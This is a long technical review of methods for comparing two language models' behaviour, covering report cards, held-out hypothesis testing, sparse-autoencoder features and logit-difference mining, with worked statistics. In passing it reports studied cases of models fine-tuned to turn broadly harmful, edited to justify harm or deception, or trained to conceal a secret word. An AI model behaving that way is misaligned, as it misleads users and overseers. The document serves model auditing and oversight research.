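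In the test, another language model receives the cards of two models and both models' answers to three test questions, and must match each card to the right set of answers. Random guessing would be right half the time. A second, tougher baseline ignores the cards and assigns the better answers to the model with the higher overall score on the topic.

| Topic | Cards | Stronger model does better | A few sample answers instead of cards |
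|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 75% | 72% | 71% |
| High-school physics | 73% | 70% | 59% |
| High-school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Willingness to accept becoming less helpful, harmless and honest | 74% | 56% | 90% |

On school subjects, the cards added zero to three points over knowing only which model was stronger. They added much more on the safety questions in the last row, but sample answers worked even better there, partly because models repeat recognisable phrases such as "As an AI language model". When the researchers removed the models' reasoning and left only their final choices, the cards worked better than the sample answers. A card can pass this test with some false entries, since the matching model needs only enough true ones to tell the two models apart.

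*Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning* (Malladi, Menon and colleagues, 2025) presents SLED, a method for comparing two classifiers, which label inputs instead of writing text. SLED starts from random inputs and uses the classifiers' gradients to adjust them until the classifiers disagree. It also makes a second set on which they agree. A penalty keeps the inputs close to ten real examples. For text, SLED replaces each result with the nearest sentence from a collection written by a language model. GPT-4o then describes when the classifiers disagree. For two hate-speech detectors, it described the disputed inputs as expressing frustration, sarcasm or ironic criticism.

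The researchers scored each description by whether a language model could use it to predict agreement or disagreement, first on the artificial inputs the description was based on, then on unseen inputs, half of which produced disagreement. Accuracy on unseen inputs averaged 72% for tables of data and 67% for text, compared with 50% for chance. Ten computer-science students and graduates reached 63.5%.

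SLED's results also show how misleading the first kind of score can be. Without the penalty, its descriptions of classifiers for varieties of rice were 92% accurate on the inputs that had produced them but only 53% accurate on unseen ones. With the penalty, accuracy on unseen inputs was 79%. SLED needs access to the classifiers' internals, and its paper reports no tests on models that generate text. Instead of artificial inputs, *VERBA* (2025) gives a language model a sample of ordinary inputs, with both models' outputs, to summarise.

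### Which sentences face unseen data

The methods differ in what they test on unseen data and in what counts as no difference.

| Method | What faces unseen data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, 2022 | Nothing | None |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2023, automatic | Nothing | V′ of zero, on the exploration half |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2023, crowdworkers | 21 single sentences | V of zero or less |
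| VibeCheck | A set of up to ten axes, jointly | 50% accuracy, or generic axes |
| Report Cards | Each pair of cards | 50% accuracy, or knowing the stronger model |
| SLED | Each whole description | 50% accuracy, or other methods' descriptions |

Only the crowdworkers' check tests individual sentences on unseen data against a null hypothesis of no difference. VibeCheck's 80% accuracy on 839 held-out prompts leaves no real doubt that the models differ and that the axes jointly capture some of the difference. It does not show that the models differ on any particular axis, because a few strong axes could account for the accuracy. The separability filter does little to remove axes on which the models do not differ. On 839 prompts without ties, such an axis would still reach the 0.05 threshold in one direction or the other about 15% of the time. The paper also gives a p-value for each axis's weight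 in the regressions, but this tests whether the axis adds information to the others, not whether, say, Llama is funnier.

An analyst could add the missing test with little extra work, since the judges have already scored the held-out prompts. In an invented example, the frozen hypothesis is that Llama is funnier. On 839 held-out prompts, the judges find Llama funnier on 300 and the other model funnier on 240, and call the rest ties. Separability is 0.07, enough to pass the filter. Applying the coin-toss calculation from McNemar's test to the 540 decided prompts gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.006, which narrowly misses the Bonferroni cut-off for ten axes. Pope and colleagues include such a test in their method.

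## How well does the full procedure recover known changes in a model?

Pope and colleagues test every sentence separately on unseen responses, so their study is the most complete published example of search, freezing and held-out testing on language models that we know of. They first tried the procedure on known changes that they had planted, and then on three real modifications with unknown side effects.

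### From a prompt bank to a score

The procedure starts by sorting a prompt bank into contexts, which are groups of related prompts. Pope and colleagues used three banks. Persona has 135 categories of 1,000 statements each, such as things an agreeable person might say, and each prompt asks whether the model would say one of them. BOLD has 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia for the model to complete. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers used the Persona categories as contexts. For the other two banks, they grouped prompts with similar embeddings, which gave 50 contexts for BOLD and 15 for TruthfulQA.

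Contexts help the search find local changes. If only answers about religion changed, 20 random pairs of responses from the whole bank might include one relevant pair or none, whereas all 20 pairs from a religious context would be relevant.

Both models answer each prompt in at most 112 tokens. The procedure then does the splitting, searching and blind scoring separately within each context. The proposer, GPT-5, has about 100 words to describe the differences in its 20 pairs of responses. Its instructions prioritize content over style and formatting, so it might not report a change like the extra tables in the newer Gemini version.

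A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, acts as the judge. A high score means a response fits the description of model 1 better than the description of model 2. The judge makes 80 to 400 of these judgments per hypothesis, half on each model's responses.

### The Mann–Whitney test and AUC

If the description is accurate, model 1's responses should tend to score higher. The Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, checks this using only the order of the scores. Suppose model 1's four responses score 90, 75, 60 and 40, and model 2's score 70, 50, 30 and 20. There are 16 ways to pair a response from model 1 with one from model 2. The 90 and the 75 each beat all four of model 2's scores, the 60 beats three, and the 40 beats two. The test statistic U is the number of wins, with ties counting as half, so U = 13. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the AUC:

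AUC = U / (n₁n₂) = 13/16 ≈ 0.81.

If the models were alike, every set of four of the eight ranks would be equally likely to belong to model 1. Of the 70 possible sets, seven give a U of 13 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 0.10. An AUC of 0.81 would be a large difference, but eight responses are too few to establish it.

Larger samples allow a normal approximation. When both sets of scores have the same distribution, the AUC averages 0.5, and *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020) gives its variance in the absence of ties as

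(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂).

With 100 responses from each model, the standard deviation is 0.041, so an AUC of 0.60 is about 2.4 standard deviations above chance (one-sided p-value of about 0.007).

*Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) recommends the AUC as an alternative to comparing averages when the data are not normally distributed. The AUC suits a judge's ratings because a step from 10 to 20 may not mean the same as a step from 80 to 90. However, the Mann–Whitney test does not account for both models answering the same prompts, so it loses the power that pairing can add.

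Pope and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to each prompt bank separately.

### Thirty-six planted personas

In the recovery test, model 1 was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and model 2 was the same model instructed to answer like a person with a certain trait, such as "a believer in Hinduism". Pope and colleagues chose 36 traits from the Persona bank that tend to show in free text, and used the matching 36 categories as contexts. They ran the procedure four times for each trait, with new prompts and hypotheses each time. The results below cover the 35 contexts that were not about the planted trait.

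One prompt asked whether attraction to people of the same gender is natural. The unmodified model cited current scientific understanding, while the model with the Hindu persona cited the Vedas and dharma. The proposer wrote that model 2 "answers through a Hindu-dharma lens".

On average, 98.8% of the contexts produced a validated hypothesis. The mean AUC was 0.94 within a hypothesis's own context and 0.88 in other contexts.

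A validated hypothesis may not describe the planted trait, so Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each one with the trait's description. It found a match in 65% of the contexts on average, and in at least one context in every run. Two of the researchers independently checked 60 of its decisions. One agreed with Gemini on 83% and the other on 77%, and they agreed with each other on 77%. Gemini was therefore about as consistent as a person, but the 65% is still a rough figure.

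The success in every run is limited evidence of recovery, because mistaken matches could produce it. If Gemini wrongly accepted 10% of hypotheses, and its errors were independent, at least one of 35 would match by mistake about 97% of the time. The share of matching contexts is more informative, and it varied widely between traits.

| Trait | Share of contexts that recovered it | Share of other traits that its prompts revealed |
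|---|---|---|
| Wants to influence the world | 88% | 59% |
| Believes in Hinduism | 86% | 50% |
| Wants a large following | 66% | 95% |
| Politically liberal | 64% | 45% |
| Against immigration | 38% | 81% |
| Against LGBTQ rights | 10% | 87% |

The model rarely expressed the last two traits even when instructed to, so there was little to find. Statements on those subjects were still good prompts for revealing other traits. Support for gun rights was hard to recover because it showed only on prompts that touched on related issues. A prompt bank chosen only for the changes an analyst expects could therefore leave out some of the most revealing prompts.

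The design also made some difference between the models almost certain. Only model 2 was told to play a survey respondent and hide that it was doing so, so any persona would make it stop talking like an AI system. The proposer could report this change without noticing the trait, and the hypothesis in the Hindu example also mentions that model 1 speaks "as a neutral AI". Hypotheses that didn't match the planted trait still had a mean AUC of 0.90. Giving model 1 the same instruction with a neutral persona would have isolated the effect of the trait.

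### How many judgments a subtle change needs

An AUC of 0.94 is also very easy to detect. With N judgments split evenly between the models, the standard deviation of the AUC under the null hypothesis is about 1/√(3N). To pass a one-sided test at level α, the observed AUC must exceed 0.5 by at least z₁₋α/√(3N), where z₁₋α is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For the test to succeed with probability 1 − β, the true gap Δ = AUC − 0.5 must be larger than that by another z₁₋β/√(3N). Solving for N gives the planning formula:

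N ≈ (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / (3Δ²).

For 80% power, z₁₋β is about 0.842. Pope and colleagues work out the 0.62 row below, and the same formula gives the others.

| True AUC | Judgments needed, α = 0.05 | Judgments needed, α = 0.00037 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 11 | 31 |
| 0.62 | 144 | 412 |
| 0.60 | 207 | 593 |
| 0.55 | 825 | 2,370 |

The stringent level, 0.00037, is the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off for the smallest of 135 p-values, so it applies when only one difference is real. When many differences are real, the number needed falls between the values in the two columns.

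The recovery test used 80 judgments per hypothesis, far more than needed to detect an AUC of 0.94. If model 2 showed its persona in a random 10% of its responses and otherwise behaved like model 1, the AUC would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.544, and the test would need about 3,100 judgments at the stringent level. The proposer would also have less evidence, since only about two of the 20 responses it is given from model 2 would show the persona. Near-perfect recovery of strong personas is therefore weak evidence that the procedure can recover subtle changes. Planting the same traits in different fractions of responses would show where the procedure starts to fail.

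The formula is only a guide because it uses the variance that the AUC would have if the models did not differ. Happ, Bathke and Brunner (2018) warn in *Optimal Sample Size Planning for the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-Test* that the variance can be very different when there is a real effect, which can leave a study with too little or too much power. *Exact Power of the Rank-Sum Test for a Continuous Variable* (2019) compared an approximation of this kind with simulated results and found errors in both directions, depending on the effect size and sample sizes.

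Ties can also make the formula overestimate how many judgments are needed. Suppose the judge only answers yes or no to whether a response contains a table, and the true rates are 10% and 16%. The AUC is 0.53, and the formula gives about 2,290 judgments at the 5% level. The standard calculation for comparing two rates gives about 770, because most pairs of responses tie, so the AUC varies much less than the formula assumes. Happ and colleagues provide a more general formula that covers ties and yes-or-no scores.

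### Three real modifications

Pope and colleagues then compared three open models with modified versions of themselves. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Modification | Prompt bank | Hypotheses | Validated | AUC, own context | AUC, other contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.703 | 0.636 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.707 | 0.661 |
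| Knowledge editing | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 | 0.681 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | none | none |
| | BOLD | 50 | 10.0 | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.67 | 0.578 | 0.536 |

The paper's prose appears to swap two of the banks, because it reports 25 validated hypotheses about distillation for TruthfulQA, when that bank produced only 15 candidates.

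The AUCs cover only the hypotheses that passed, and they come from the same scores that decided which ones passed. This selection makes the AUCs somewhat too high, especially for weak effects. Scoring fresh responses would give a fairer estimate.

**Reasoning distillation** trains one model on the written-out reasoning of another, here Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model kept to the prompt, worked through it step by step and presented itself as an AI without personal goals. The original drifted into anecdotes and sometimes endorsed harmful statements. A test that records only yes or no would miss some of these changes. On statements about narcissism, the probability of agreement rose by only 0.04, but a hypothesis about the same statements had an AUC of 0.90. The original bluntly endorsed or rejected them, while the distilled model analysed their terms and social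 consequences.

**Knowledge editing** changes a fact stored in a model by directly altering its weights. The researchers made ten such edits to Llama 3 8B. One changed the city where Abel Seyler was living when he died to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another made Tajikistan the answer to a similar question about Mohammad Naseem. The edited model brought up the politics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR in response to unrelated prompts. In one BOLD context about entertainers, it often recast them as exiles, prisoners or victims of assassination. The hypothesis describing this pattern had an AUC of 0.877 in that context but only 0.555 elsewhere.

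Pope and colleagues attribute this drift to spillover from the edits. That is plausible, but none of the ten new facts mentions Belarus or the USSR. One way to test the explanation would be to use places from another part of the world in the edits and check whether the drift moves with them. The edited model also turned many prompts into questionnaires with rating scales, and it seemed more willing to justify harm or deception. On the Persona bank's usual yes-or-no measure, its agreement changed by only about 0.015 on average.

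**Unlearning** aims to remove specific knowledge, in this case what Llama 2 7B knew about Harry Potter. None of the 135 Persona hypotheses passed in any run, but about ten of the 50 BOLD hypotheses did. The modified model more often left sentences unfinished, gave generic answers or got facts wrong, and testing only the Persona hypotheses would have missed this damage. None of the BOLD hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter.

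Each unlearning hypothesis received 400 judgments, compared with 200 for editing and 120 for distillation. The planning formula gives a single difference with an AUC of 0.62 nearly an 80% chance of passing, but one with an AUC of 0.55 only about a 5% chance. The fact that no hypotheses passed on Persona is therefore good evidence against large differences of the kinds the proposer described, but weak evidence against a single small one. Many small differences are also unlikely, since the mean AUC over all the Persona hypotheses was 0.50.

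The researchers rank distillation as the largest change, then editing, then unlearning. The Persona results fit that order, but on BOLD more hypotheses passed for editing than for distillation, perhaps partly because each editing hypothesis received more judgments.

### Cost and the choice of judge

The average cost of about $0.09 per hypothesis covers the proposer, the judge and a model that summarises the findings, but not the computing needed to generate 16,000 to 82,000 responses per comparison. In the unlearning runs on Persona, the judge processed about 304,000 tokens per hypothesis and the proposer about 5,000. The proposer still accounted for more than half of the cost because the judge's tokens were much cheaper. At those prices, the 2,370 judgments needed to detect an AUC of 0.55 would cost about $0.19 per hypothesis, so the number of suitable held-out prompts may be a greater constraint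 than cost.

Pope and colleagues also reran the procedure with two other judges. These are the numbers of validated hypotheses out of 200, added up across the three prompt banks.

| Judge | Distillation | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 158 | 88 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 160 | 42 | 1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 134 | 50 | 2 |

All three judges found far less for unlearning than for the other changes, and the choice of judge mattered most where the effects were weak. A judge that separates the responses poorly lowers the test's power without creating more false findings, so the low counts in the last two rows don't refute Qwen's ten findings. Still, a developer using either of the other judges would have concluded that unlearning had almost no side effects.

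The number of validated hypotheses also depends on how the proposer searches. After every ten provisional successes, the program summarised the themes found so far and instructed the proposer to look for others. With Gemini as the judge, turning this step off raised the number of validated Persona hypotheses from 9 to 18 for editing and from 117 to 124 for distillation, probably because the proposer then returned more often to the easiest differences. The number is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Showing the proposer 10 or 30 responses from each model instead of 20 made little consistent difference.

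### Bundled claims and untested themes

Any description that helps the judge tell the models apart scores well on the test, so the proposer often puts several claims in one sentence. One validated hypothesis about distillation, with an AUC of 0.90, covers step-by-step reasoning, definitions of terms, practical advice, references to the "Chinese Dream" and a leftover tag from the reasoning that the researchers had tried to remove. The judge might have used only one or two of these. Some claims can't apply beyond the exploration set. One hypothesis about unlearning describes what each model answered about one actor, but the prompts behind those answers could not appear in the held-out set.

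Shorter hypotheses would reduce this problem. When Pope and colleagues condensed some of the descriptions by hand, the AUC fell from 0.875 to 0.838 for a hypothesis about immigration and from 0.900 to 0.746 for one about narcissism. An analyst could find out which claims hold by splitting a description into single claims before opening the held-out set, then testing each one and correcting for the larger number of tests.

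The paper's most readable findings are themes, which GPT-5 wrote after reading all the validated hypotheses. No judge scored the themes themselves. The drift towards Belarus, Albania and the USSR has broad support: GPT-5 cited 30 hypotheses from all three banks for it, and it would be easy to check by counting those names in fresh responses. But the unlearning summary lists offensive or threatening content as a theme based on one hypothesis, which mentions a single quote. Pope and colleagues suggest testing themes in future work.

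The procedure can also miss a real difference because the hypothesis describing it is ambiguous. On TruthfulQA, the proposer sometimes described the two models' typical errors without making clear which model was more reliable. The judge could then separate the models' responses but score them in the wrong direction, giving an AUC below 0.5. The one-sided test rejects such hypotheses.

### Repeated responses and missing controls

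TruthfulQA has only about 54 questions per context, so the researchers generated between 20 and 100 responses to each question. If half of the questions were held out, 200 judgments would cover about 27 questions, with about seven judgments each. The Mann–Whitney test treats all 200 as independent, so when the models differ on only a few questions, repeated responses can make those differences look like a pattern that would hold on new questions. Treating each question as one observation, as in the earlier example with eight prompts, would avoid this. The repeated responses alone would not produce many false findings for two identical models, because both would answer the same questions. The BOLD results are less exposed to the problem because each context has more than 470 prompts, with one response from each model to each prompt.

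Pope and colleagues do not report a control that compares two identical models. The closest is the zero on Persona after unlearning, but those two models did differ. The null test that Kaplan asks for would run the whole procedure on two sets of responses from one unchanged model. Any hypothesis validated in these runs would be false, so at most about 5% of the runs should validate one. A higher rate would indicate a leak between the two sets of prompts or a fault in the test.

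The average AUC barely changed from run to run, but each run produced new hypotheses, so the repeated runs don't show whether a particular finding would pass again.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did retest individual findings. The researchers used language models to search for patterns in a single model's behaviour, such as the dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English, and then tested each reported pattern with 100 new queries. When the searching models relied on their own judgment, the estimated share of false findings ranged from about 40% to 95%, depending on the method. The researchers then reserved half of the queries for a separate test and applied a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg method based on e-values. This reduced the share of false findings to around the 10% target, but it also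 reduced the number of true findings by an average of 36%.

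## Can learned features or token probabilities supply the readable differences?

Pope and colleagues rely on a language model to find a difference in 20 pairs of responses. Another approach is to measure thousands of features on every response, or on every word, and pick out those that differ most between the two models. These features can come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or from the probabilities that the two models assign to tokens, so an analyst doesn't have to choose them in advance.

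### A third model reads the responses

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare models with the help of a third one, the reader. When a language model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers x, its activations. An SAE converts x into a longer list a, then tries to rebuild x from it:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

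Training adjusts the weights W and b so that x̂ stays close to x while nearly all entries of a are zero. Each entry is a feature, and the tokens that activate it tend to share a meaning, such as dogs. The reader model was Llama 3.3 70B. Its SAE had 65,536 features, and 61,521 of them already had labels in words.

The reader needs only the text of the responses, so it can be used to compare closed models that outsiders can reach only through an API, which lets a program send prompts and receive answers. The features describe how the reader represents the responses, so they can't be used to learn about the computation inside the models that wrote them.

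The search has four steps:

1. The reader processes every response. A feature counts as present if it is active on at least one token.
2. A program computes the share of each model's responses that contain each feature and subtracts one share from the other. This is STUCCO's support difference, applied to single features instead of conjunctions.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes new labels for up to 200 features with the largest gaps above 3 percentage points. For each one, it compares ten texts that activate the feature with ten that do not.
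4. A language model condenses the relabelled features into at most ten hypotheses, and a judge checks each hypothesis on every response.

Jiang and colleagues tried the ranking on responses that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 known tones. For the casual tone, the feature with the largest gap had a label about casual slang. For the imaginative tone, the label was about groups gathering to share stories. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same meaning), the top five features averaged 0.80 for similarity to the true tone. Asking GPT-5 directly for the main difference scored 0.78. GPT-5 did better on film descriptions sorted by genre, scoring 0.90 against 0.75 for the features.

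The best-known finding comes from comparing Grok-4 with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 was 20 points more likely to clarify ambiguities and 46 points more likely to invite further interaction. In one riddle about a carton of eggs, the question was how many had left the "basket". Grok-4 pointed out that there was no earlier mention of a basket and worked through what the question might mean. Producing hypotheses with language models alone cost two to eight times as much as the SAE method.

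All four steps use the same responses, so the judge's check can catch a bad label but not a difference that arose by chance. If two identical models each answered 1,000 prompts, the frequency of a feature that appears at random in a tenth of responses would still differ between them by 3 percentage points or more about 2.5% of the time. Gaps of 20 or 46 points are too large to be due to chance, but a gap of 3 or 4 points needs to be tested on new responses.

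The researchers did collect new responses for one hypothesis. Their search across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, suggested that newer models personify objects more when they play a character. According to the judge, newer models did personify objects more often on 185 newly written role-play prompts, and GPT-5 did so almost every time.

Another follow-up began with 10,000 examples from the training data of the model Tulu-3. The SAE features linked mathematics in the prompts with "hope" in the responses because of the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tests on new prompts showed that Tulu-3 had learned the phrase and also used it on some coding questions, while a Llama model of the same size never wrote it.

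### Features against sentences

Kempf and colleagues compared an SAE method with one in which a language model describes the differences. They ran both methods on the same responses to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and scored the resulting hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts.

In the sentence-based method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two responses to each prompt. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" fall into the same cluster. Gemini summarises each cluster as one hypothesis, whose direction follows the majority of the original differences. The program drops a cluster if fewer than 65% of its differences agree on the direction.

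The researchers also changed the SAE method so that the reader sees the prompt as well as the response, because a response like "Yes, you should do it" means something very different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?".

For each held-out pair of responses, a judge decides whether the hypothesis fits model A, model B or neither, without knowing the predicted direction. Let J be 1 if the judge picks the predicted model, −1 if it picks the other one, and 0 for neither. With n prompts,

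frequency f(h) = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / n,

accuracy acc(h) = (number with J = 1) / (number with J ≠ 0).

The difference in rates that Jiang and colleagues report corresponds to f × (2 acc − 1), where f is the share of prompts a hypothesis applies to and acc is how often it is right on those prompts. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, as does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. But the evidence for the first is much stronger. On 500 prompts, the first is right 50 times out of 50, while the second is right 275 times out of 500 (one-sided p ≈ 0.014).

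The first experiment compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a version fine-tuned (trained further) on risky financial advice. Such training can make a model harmful on other subjects too. The sentence-based method produced the hypothesis that the fine-tuned model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". It had 100% accuracy but a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). Kempf and colleagues report no p-values for individual hypotheses, but the coin-toss calculation from McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1/2¹⁷, or about 0.000008, which would remain significant after correction for thousands of hypotheses.

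One SAE hypothesis combined frequent pronouns with aggressive strategies for rapid growth. It applied to 3.4% of prompts, and its accuracy was 82.4% (14 out of 17). The one-sided p-value is about 0.006, which would fail a Bonferroni correction for eight or more hypotheses.

Only the sentence-based method reported how much shorter the fine-tuned model's responses were (an average of 68 tokens, against 496). The SAE method records whether each feature occurs anywhere in a response, so it doesn't measure length directly. Length can also distort the gaps it measures between the models. If a feature is active on a random 0.2% of tokens in both models' responses, it will appear in about 13% of 68-token responses and 63% of 496-token responses. The gap is 50 percentage points, even though the feature is equally frequent per token in both models. Comparing excerpts of equal length would remove this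 effect.

Both methods detected the newer Gemini version's extra tables. The sentence-based hypothesis was that this version "uses tables to present organized and structured information". Its frequency on the held-out prompts was 11.4%, close to the 13.9% of responses in which a direct count had found tables. The SAE hypothesis referred to pipe and hyphen characters. Three language models rated the abstractness of each hypothesis from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.0 for the sentence-based hypothesis and 1.33 for the SAE one. The SAE method described the increase in mathematical notation more explicitly.

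Average accuracy was above 87% for both methods on the fine-tuned models, but on the Gemini versions it was 63% for sentences and 72% for SAE features. Frequencies were broadly similar. These results are less favourable to SAEs than the earlier ones, but the two studies do not conflict. Jiang and colleagues found the clearest advantage for SAEs when they compared one model with nine others. When they compared pairs of models, the SAE hypotheses covered about as many responses as the alternatives, or slightly fewer.

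### A difference that neither method found

Kempf and colleagues also tested both methods on a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption, but both detected real side effects of the training, which made the model's responses shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive.

The training had worked, because the model showed the assumption on questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?". The researchers then had a language model rate each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts on how likely it was to reveal an assumption about gender. Only 57 scored at least 4 out of 5. The researchers sampled 200 responses per prompt from each model, and fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger check, with 513 highly rated prompts from a pool of 19,855, gave the same result.

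The researchers conclude that no method that reads only the responses could have found the behaviour in them, because it barely appeared there. They suggest using prompts aimed at the behaviour, or access to the model's internals. Judging the responses was also difficult. Two travel articles gave nearly the same advice about modest dress, "especially for women", but the judge classified one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. An agent could choose better prompts, and researchers have tried one on this same model.

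### Missing concepts and false exclusives

An SAE can report only the concepts in its dictionary. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to every method with a fixed set of concepts. They instead use models that other researchers had trained to describe activations in free text, and apply them to the difference between two models' activations. This method recovered the secret word from most models in a set trained to conceal one. It was better than a baseline without access to internals, but worse than the best existing methods, at detecting models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training.

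The dictionary also depends on the training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists duplicate features and features that change between training runs among the known failures of SAEs. Two equally good SAEs could therefore lead to different hypotheses from the same responses.

Researchers with access to the models' internals can apply an SAE to the models' own activations, without a reader. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) does this for fine-tuned versions of a small Gemma model and ranks features by how much more strongly they activate than in the base model. But an SAE trained on the base model may lack features for concepts that fine-tuning introduced.

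A crosscoder addresses this by learning one dictionary from both models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. If a feature's direction is close to zero in the base model, the feature appears exclusive to the fine-tuned one. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this can be an artefact. The penalty that keeps the features sparse can shrink the base model's direction to zero even when that model has the concept. The crosscoder may also represent the base model's version of the concept with other features. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, these errors affected many of the apparently exclusive features, and a different sparsity rule greatly reduced the errors. A claim that only one model has a concept therefore needs a direct check on the other model.

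### Words that one model predicts better

Token probabilities offer a more detailed view than finished responses, since they include what a model might have written. Kempf and colleagues briefly tried using them to find the points in a response where two models disagree most. Their score for each position was

KL / (H₁ + H₂),

where KL measures how far apart the two models' next-token distributions are, and H₁ and H₂ measure how uncertain each model is. Dividing by the uncertainty favours positions where both models are confident but disagree. At the top-scoring points they sampled 20 continuations from each model. Most differences concerned formatting, such as one dollar sign or two before an equation.

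*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares the probabilities two models give to text that neither model wrote. It searches about 80 million words from web pages, books, code, academic papers and an encyclopedia for groups of words in context that one model predicts better than the other. The method needs the probability each model gives to a specified word, which many commercial APIs do not provide.

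Each word becomes a list of 770 numbers, made up of a 768-number embedding of the word in its context and the probabilities from the two models. An SAE with 3,000 features is trained on these lists and groups words that have similar contexts and similar probabilities. The two probabilities would have little influence among so many numbers, so the researchers scale them up until they account for 70% of the list's magnitude.

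For each feature, the method takes up to 50 of the words that activate it most. It keeps the feature if the median gap between the two models' probabilities is more than 0.1, or if one model's is typically more than 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels the groups, and the researchers correct or discard poor labels by hand.

This can reveal differences that don't show up in an overall score. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, was almost the same for Llama 2 13B (8.77) and OLMo 2 13B (8.76), but comparisons between these two families produced more distinct features than any others. For example, Llama was better at predicting runs of tabs and OLMo at predicting commas. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had a much worse perplexity than the base version, but it predicted words better in 17 of the 26 groups that separated them.

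All of this is search, because the researchers used the same words to train the SAE, select the groups and supply the labels. For a separate test, they picked eight strings from the features that separated the two 13B models and predicted which model would write each string more often. They sampled 500 texts from each model without a prompt and used a Mann–Whitney test to compare how often each string appeared.

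Six of the eight predictions had a p-value below 0.05. The p-value for tabs, which Llama wrote more often, was 0.000048. All six would remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%, and three would after a Bonferroni correction. "Morrow", from the old spelling "to-morrow", appeared in none of the texts. The researchers then searched 5,000 texts of any length and found it 20 times in Llama's and never in OLMo's, but they chose to do this second search after the first had found nothing.

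This test used unseen data, with directions fixed in advance, but it checked a simpler claim than the one the features suggest. It counted tabs anywhere, while the features describe tabs in particular contexts. Unprompted text also differs from answers to users, so the result may not apply to a chatbot.

### Diff Mining

BehaviorBox considers only the word that actually comes next in the text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, consider every token that could come next. They compare a base model with a fine-tuned version by their logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. For a context x and a token v, the logit difference is

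Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥ(x) in the fine-tuned model − ℓᵥ(x) in the base model.

The contexts come from a fixed collection of ordinary text that need not relate to the fine-tuning. Both models must divide text into the same tokens. By default, the method uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 documents, which gives 30,000 contexts. For document n and position t, let S(n,t) be the K tokens with the largest differences, where K is usually 100. The method counts how often each token appears in these sets,

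s(v) = Σₙ Σₜ 1[v ∈ S(n,t)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. It then lists the tokens with the highest counts.

Here is an invented example with three tokens and three contexts.

| Context | cake | oven | script |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The meeting began with" | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| "At the weekend they" | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| "To start the program, open the" | −1 | −2 | 8 |

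With K = 1, "cake" has a count of 2 because it has the largest difference in two contexts, and "script" has a count of 1. "Script" has the larger average difference (2.0 against 1.7), but only because of a single context. Counting favours tokens whose logits rise consistently across contexts. A logit increase of 2 multiplies a token's odds by about 7.4 relative to a token whose logit stays the same, yet "cake" could still be too unlikely to appear in any response. The method can therefore detect differences that a comparison of responses would miss.

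A single list mixes everything the model learned. To separate the topics, the researchers put the differences in a matrix M with one row per context and one column per token. They keep only the K largest values in each row and set the rest, along with any negative ones, to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

M ≈ W H,

by minimising the squared error. Each row of H is a topic, and W gives the strength of each topic in each context. With K = 2, the example becomes:

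| Context | Row of M | Strength of topic 1 | Strength of topic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 0, 0, 8 | 0 | 8 |

Topic 1 is (2, 1, 0), which combines "cake" and "oven", and topic 2 is (0, 0, 1), which contains only "script". Multiplying each topic by its strength reproduces M exactly.

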